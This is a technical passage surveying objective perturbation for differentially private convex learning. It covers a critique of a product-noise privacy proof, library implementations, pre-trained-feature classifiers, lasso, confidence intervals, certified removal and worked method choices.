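Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, claim to make AMP much more accurate by changing the distribution of its noise. They choose the noise vector's direction uniformly at random, as Gaussian noise does, but set its length to the absolute value of a single normal variable multiplied by a scale σ_M. They call this product noise. For a model with 47,236 parameters, like the one for RCV1, their formula at ε = 0.1 gives a vector about a fifteenth as long, on average, as Gaussian noise.

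The paper tests AMP with product noise on MNIST, Synthetic-H, Real-sim and RCV1. For logistic regression at ε = 0.1, accuracy reached 87.0% on Synthetic-H and 87.3% on RCV1, higher than AMP with Gaussian noise reached even at ε = 1. On Real-sim at ε = 10, product noise gave 94.5%, compared with 93.5% for both the best Gaussian version and the model trained without privacy. The paper attributes such results to the noise regularising the model and preventing overfitting. It does not compare AMP with DP-SGD on these convex models.

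However, the privacy proof leaves out a term. In M dimensions, the possible noise vectors of length r form a sphere whose area grows like r^(M−1). To get the density of a particular vector, we have to divide the density of its length by that area. The proof compares only the densities of the lengths. If the same output requires noise of length r under one dataset and r′ under the other, the proof omits

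(M − 1)·ln(r′/r)

from the privacy loss.

This term is large when M is large. For a single release of M = 47,236 numbers with sensitivity 1 at ε = 0.1, the formula gives σ_M of about 932, and the noise vector is shorter than 93 in about 8% of draws. Suppose the noise vector has length 93 and one record shifts the result by 1 at right angles to it. The noise vectors that would produce the same output with and without that record differ in length by only 0.006%, but multiplying by M − 1 gives a privacy loss of 2.7. That is 27 times the stated ε, and shorter noise vectors give larger losses.

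The proof therefore does not support the stated guarantee, and the higher accuracy may result simply from adding too little noise. Liu and colleagues would need to recalculate σ_M with the missing term before their results could be evidence for objective perturbation.

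## When is objective perturbation still the better choice?

Objective perturbation is still a good choice for a small logistic regression or support vector machine that the trainer will release once, under a tight privacy budget. For linear regression and linear classifiers with many classes, other methods that exploit convexity usually do better. DP-SGD remains the practical choice for neural networks.

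Five conditions favour objective perturbation:

- The model is a generalised linear model with a smooth convex loss. Other convex losses need much more noise, and non-convex ones break the proof.
- The trainer knows a limit on the length of the feature vectors without looking at the data. The bounds L and β follow from it.
- ε is small. Redberg and colleagues found that paying for DP-SGD's learning-rate search costs the most accuracy there.
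- The trainer has no similar public data on which to tune DP-SGD's learning rate.
- The trainer needs only one model. Each new release needs a fresh noise vector, so a hospital that refits its model every month for a year needs √12, or about 3.5, times as much noise in each.

DP-SGD also pays for retraining, although the trainer can publish the intermediate models of a single run at no extra cost.

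### What the libraries offer

IBM's Python library diffprivlib trains logistic regression with the gamma-noise version of objective perturbation. According to IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.models.logistic_regression* (2019), the user supplies ε and a maximum feature vector length, and the program shortens any longer vector. If the user omits the maximum, the program takes it from the data and warns that this leaks information.

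With three or more classes, the program trains one classifier per class and divides ε equally among them. IBM's example uses a dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species. At ε = 2, each classifier gets ε = 0.67, and the model labels 52.7% of the flowers correctly. Ordinary logistic regression labels nearly all of them correctly, but 150 records are very few for private training.

The program adds no output noise to cover the solver's error, and its default tolerance is loose. The solver may stop once every coordinate of the averaged gradient is below 0.0001. With 20,000 records, a coordinate of the summed gradient can then be as large as 2, which is twice the maximum length of one record's gradient when L = 1. If the solver reaches its iteration limit, the program issues a warning but still returns the model. The stated ε therefore holds only approximately, although the solver will often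 get much closer to the minimum than the tolerance requires.

TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.logistic_objective_perturbation* implements the 2012 Gaussian version of objective perturbation. It trains for as many passes as the user chooses and returns the test accuracy after each pass instead of a model, so it suits experiments better than deployment.

*DPpack* (Giddens and Liu, 2023) is an R package that offers both output and objective perturbation for logistic regression and support vector machines, along with private tuning of the regulariser. It also supports support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which can separate classes along a curve. Such a model normally stores some of its training records, so publishing it would expose them. DPpack avoids this by converting each record into a fixed number of random features and training a linear model on those, which keeps the problem convex.

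Some recent software, though, uses noisy gradients even for generalised linear models. *Differentially Private Classical Statistical Inference* (Bijalwan, 2026) fits them with DP-SGD, using 1,000 full-batch steps by default. The manual describes its privacy accounting as an "advanced-composition heuristic", which is much looser than modern accountants.

### Linear classifiers on pre-trained features

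An image network turns a photo into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns those features into a prediction. Suppose a developer trains the network on public images, freezes all but the final layer, and uses the private images only to fit that layer. Each private image's features φ(x) are then fixed, and the prediction θᵀφ(x) is linear in the layer's weights θ, so the logistic loss is convex. GCON applies the same idea to graphs.

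In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020), Tramèr and Boneh trained linear classifiers on features from ScatterNet, a fixed set of wavelet filters that needs no training and therefore no public data. These classifiers beat earlier private convolutional networks at every ε tested, up to 3. On CIFAR-10, even the worst settings for the linear classifier beat the best settings for a network trained from scratch.

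*Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) later found that learned features gave better private classifiers than ScatterNet features did. In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022), Mehta, Krichene and colleagues then trained only the last layer on features from networks pre-trained on JFT, a large internal Google image collection. The table gives their best test accuracies.

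| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy | Previous best at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | 84.3% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 86.7% |

These results show that a convex last layer can compete with private training of deeper networks. They are weaker evidence for objective perturbation, because Mehta and colleagues got all of them with other methods.

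Objective perturbation works poorly with many classes. Its proof does not cover the softmax loss, which trains all classes jointly, so the trainer has to fit a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. Every record affects all m classifiers, so each one needs √m times as much noise as a single classifier would, which is a factor of 3.2 for 10 classes and 32 for 1,000. DP-SGD can use the softmax loss directly. If the feature vectors have length 1, one record's joint gradient is at most √2 long, however many classes there are.

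Mehta and colleagues use least squares to keep the noise from growing with the number of classes. The solution for each class depends on a matrix of feature products, G = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and on two similar sums over that class's own records. They add noise to G once and use the noisy G for every class. The noise does not grow because each record affects only G and the sums for its own class.

They also tested a private form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step. It adds noise to the Hessian as well as the gradient, and for ImageNet the Hessian has about 2.8 billion entries. Least squares did better at small ε and Newton's method at large ε. Their third method, DP-FC, replaces the Hessian with the matrix of feature products, which needs noise added only once. It gave most of the best results for ε of 0.5 and above.

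Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argued in 2022 that pre-training on "public" data may cause harm. People who post photos online have not necessarily agreed to their use in training, and a privacy guarantee for the private images does not protect them. Some of the pre-training data, such as JFT, is not available to the public.

They also questioned whether the standard tests resemble real private data. CIFAR-10 contains ordinary photos of animals and vehicles, much like those on the web. Mehta and colleagues reached 97.4% accuracy on it even at ε = 0.01, which suggests that the pre-trained features already separated the classes and the private images added little. Features learned from web photos may work much worse on medical scans.

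### Other methods for convex problems

For linear regression with few features, adding noise to sufficient statistics is often the better choice. Apart from a constant, the squared loss depends on the data only through XᵀX, the matrix of feature products, and Xᵀy, the products of features and labels. Once the trainer has released noisy versions of both, anyone can fit the model with any regulariser without further privacy loss. Objective perturbation would need a clipped loss or a bounded region.

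AdaSSP (Wang, 2018) also estimates the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX privately and adds more regularisation when it is small. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (Aryanfard, Henzinger and Rostamkhani, 2026) gives a counterexample to AdaSSP's accuracy theorem and slightly changes the algorithm to repair the result. The new bound on the excess loss is proportional to √d/ε when the data are poorly conditioned. The paper also proves that, for regression with bounded coefficients, no private method can avoid an error of about √d at ε = 1, up to logarithmic factors.

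The method's weakness is that it adds noise to a whole d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. Suppose 20,000 records have 100 features each, with feature vectors of length 1 spread evenly over all directions and labels between −1 and 1. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are then about 200. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with the budget split between the two statistics, noise can shift the eigenvalues by about 106. With 20 features, the eigenvalues are about 1,000 and the shift is about 47.

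Libraries can also implement objective perturbation badly. IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.models.linear_regression* (2019) adds Laplace noise to each coefficient of the squared loss separately. With 20 features, it divides the privacy budget among 231 coefficients. It also miscalculates the noise for each feature's sum of squares by using only the feature's lower bound. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 and the model has no intercept, that sum gets no noise.

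Sufficient statistics also suit repeated releases, because a tree of noisy sums like the one in DP-FTRL can keep them up to date. Aryanfard and colleagues used this approach to publish a new regression after every record. On three real datasets, the best earlier method had between 1.06 and 17.5 times as much error as their version with a proven accuracy bound.

Output perturbation is easier to implement than objective perturbation. It can be nearly as accurate when the regulariser contributes most of the curvature, but such a strong regulariser biases the model heavily.

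Full-batch noisy gradient descent is also practical on a few thousand records, where the extra computation hardly matters. For logistic regression, a step size of 1/(nβ) is safe in theory, so if n is public the trainer doesn't have to search for a step size, but still has to choose the number of steps.

### Sparse regression

Kifer and colleagues extended objective perturbation in 2012 mainly to fit sparse models such as the lasso, in which most coefficients are exactly zero. Output perturbation destroys this sparsity because it adds noise to every coefficient, including the zeros.

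Objective perturbation can preserve the lasso's zero coefficients. In a simple problem with one feature that has no relation to the outcome, the coefficient stays at zero as long as the random tilt is smaller in magnitude than w, the weight of the lasso's penalty. The coefficient becomes nonzero in 0.3% of draws if the tilt's standard deviation is w/3, and in 32% if it is w.

*Privacy-Accuracy Trade-offs in High-Dimensional LASSO under Perturbation Mechanisms* (Sakata and Tanzawa, 2026) studies the lasso when the numbers of records and coefficients grow in proportion. They found that objective perturbation could leak less than output perturbation when replacing one record left the set of non-zero coefficients unchanged, but that too much noise made the estimate unstable and increased the leak.

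In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Private LASSO under Heterogeneous Covariates via Anisotropic Objective Perturbation*, Tanzawa and Sakata (2026) found that their solver typically converges only while the model has fewer non-zero coefficients than the dataset has records. More noise produces more non-zero coefficients, which can make the solver unstable. Features on small scales make this worse because the objective curves less in their directions, so the same tilt moves their coefficients further. Giving those features less noise kept the solver stable in simulations and improved both accuracy and privacy. However, the scales come from the data, so measuring them may use some of the privacy budget.

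Both papers measure the privacy loss averaged over random datasets, so neither establishes (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The average can be small even if a few unusual people have almost no protection. The papers' objective also lacks the gradient bound and quadratic regulariser that the standard proof needs. An analyst who needs a formal guarantee could use private Frank-Wolfe, which did best on Iyengar and colleagues' sparse synthetic dataset.

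### Confidence intervals

A medical researcher usually wants to know how uncertain a coefficient is, as well as its value. After private training, the uncertainty comes from both the limited sample and the privacy noise. Objective perturbation makes the two easy to combine, because they enter the same equation. If θ₀ holds the true parameters and S is the sum of the records' gradients there, then for light regularisation

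θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −H⁻¹(S + b).

The covariance of θ̂ is therefore about H⁻¹(V + σ²I)H⁻¹, where V is the covariance of S and I is the identity matrix. The trainer knows σ, but H and V depend on the data, so using their exact values would leak information. Wang, Kifer and Lee (2018), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Empirical Risk Minimization*, spend part of the privacy budget on noisy estimates of both. For linear regression, Bijalwan's package instead computes its standard intervals from a non-private covariance estimate, so publishing them reveals more than the stated ε allows.

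Wang, Kifer and Lee got shorter confidence intervals from objective perturbation than from output perturbation when δ = 0. Under zCDP, a privacy definition suited to Gaussian noise, output perturbation gave much shorter intervals. But they used Gaussian noise only for output perturbation and kept gamma noise for objective perturbation, so the second result is weak evidence of how the modern Gaussian version of objective perturbation would compare.

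The regulariser also biases the coefficients towards zero, which can leave an interval centred on the wrong value. *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) corrects this by searching for the true parameters that would, after simulated sampling and private training, produce results like the published ones. This requires no further access to the data, but it requires a model of how the features are distributed. In the logistic regression example, the analyst therefore also releases noisy moments of the single feature.

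### Removing a record after training

A person may ask a company to delete their data from a trained model. Retraining without the record works but can be slow. In 2020, Guo, Goldstein, Hannun and van der Maaten proposed certified removal, which updates the model with little computation and uses the random linear term of objective perturbation to hide the record's remaining influence.

Suppose the deleted record has gradient g at the trained parameters θ̂, and H is the Hessian for the remaining records. One Newton step moves the parameters to θ̂ + H⁻¹g. If the loss were quadratic, this would be the new minimum. For other losses, the step leaves a small gradient r, so the updated model is the minimiser for the noise vector b − r instead of b. If r is small compared with the noise, the updated model is hard to distinguish from one trained without the record.

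For example, in logistic regression on 20,000 records with a total curvature of 255 in every direction, the Newton step has length at most 1/255, and a Taylor bound limits the length of r to about 0.015. Hiding r therefore takes about 70 times less noise than hiding a whole gradient of length 1. If the only known curvature were a regulariser of λ = 5, the bound would be 38, too large to be useful, so Guo and colleagues compute a tighter limit from the data. They keep a running total of these limits over successive deletions and retrain when it gets too large.

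Certified removal guarantees much less than differential privacy. It covers only people who ask for deletion, and only the model after the update. The model may reveal a lot about everyone else, and someone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one. Differential privacy protects every record from the start. It also provides a form of removal without any update, because the trained model is already similar to one trained without the record, although the guarantee weakens as more people leave.

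### Three worked choices

Objective perturbation is the better choice for a hospital that wants to publish a logistic regression model predicting readmission from 20,000 patient records. Each record has 20 features, including the constant for the intercept, and the hospital limits the length of each feature vector to 1. It has no similar public data and chooses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

With λ = 5, the formula of Redberg and colleagues gives σ of about 4.6. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, the data contribute a curvature of about 250, and the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.018. The ordinary sampling error is about 0.063, so the privacy noise raises the combined error by only about 4%. The 2012 settings, which *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism* (2025) lists for logistic regression, would more than double the noise. At ε = 0.1 and λ = 25, the noise would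 be about 0.15, more than twice the sampling error.

Full-batch noisy gradient descent would do almost as well on such evenly spread features. After 60 steps of size 1/(nβ), its noise would be about 0.021, and 5% of the initial error would remain. But medical features are often strongly correlated, and in a direction with a curvature of only 10, those 60 steps would remove just 11% of the initial error. Objective perturbation would be noisy there too, at about 0.31, but its solver can run until it reaches the minimum. Objective perturbation is the better choice here because the hospital cannot find the right number of gradient steps without spending privacy budget.

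The hospital should use AMP with a strict gradient check. The older gamma version would also be acceptable because there are so few features. For replace-one neighbours, the gamma version's noise vector has an average length of about 44, compared with 41 for the Gaussian version, and it achieves δ = 0.

Noisy least squares or DP-FC is the better choice for a company that wants to sort 50,000 private photos into 100 categories, using features from a network pre-trained on images it has the right to use. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images and classes, least squares gave the best result at ε = 0.1, and DP-FC did from ε = 0.5 upwards. The number of classes is the deciding factor, because objective perturbation would need 100 separate classifiers, each with ten times the noise. With only two classes, it would again be a reasonable choice.

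**DP-SGD is the better choice for fine-tuning a language model.** Objective perturbation needs a convex loss, and the loss is not convex in the weights that fine-tuning changes, even with LoRA, because the model multiplies two of LoRA's added matrices together. Training only the final layer would make the loss convex, but that layer uses a softmax over tens of thousands of word pieces, and the efficient proof for objective perturbation does not cover a softmax. DP-SGD works in both cases because it needs only a clipped gradient for each record.
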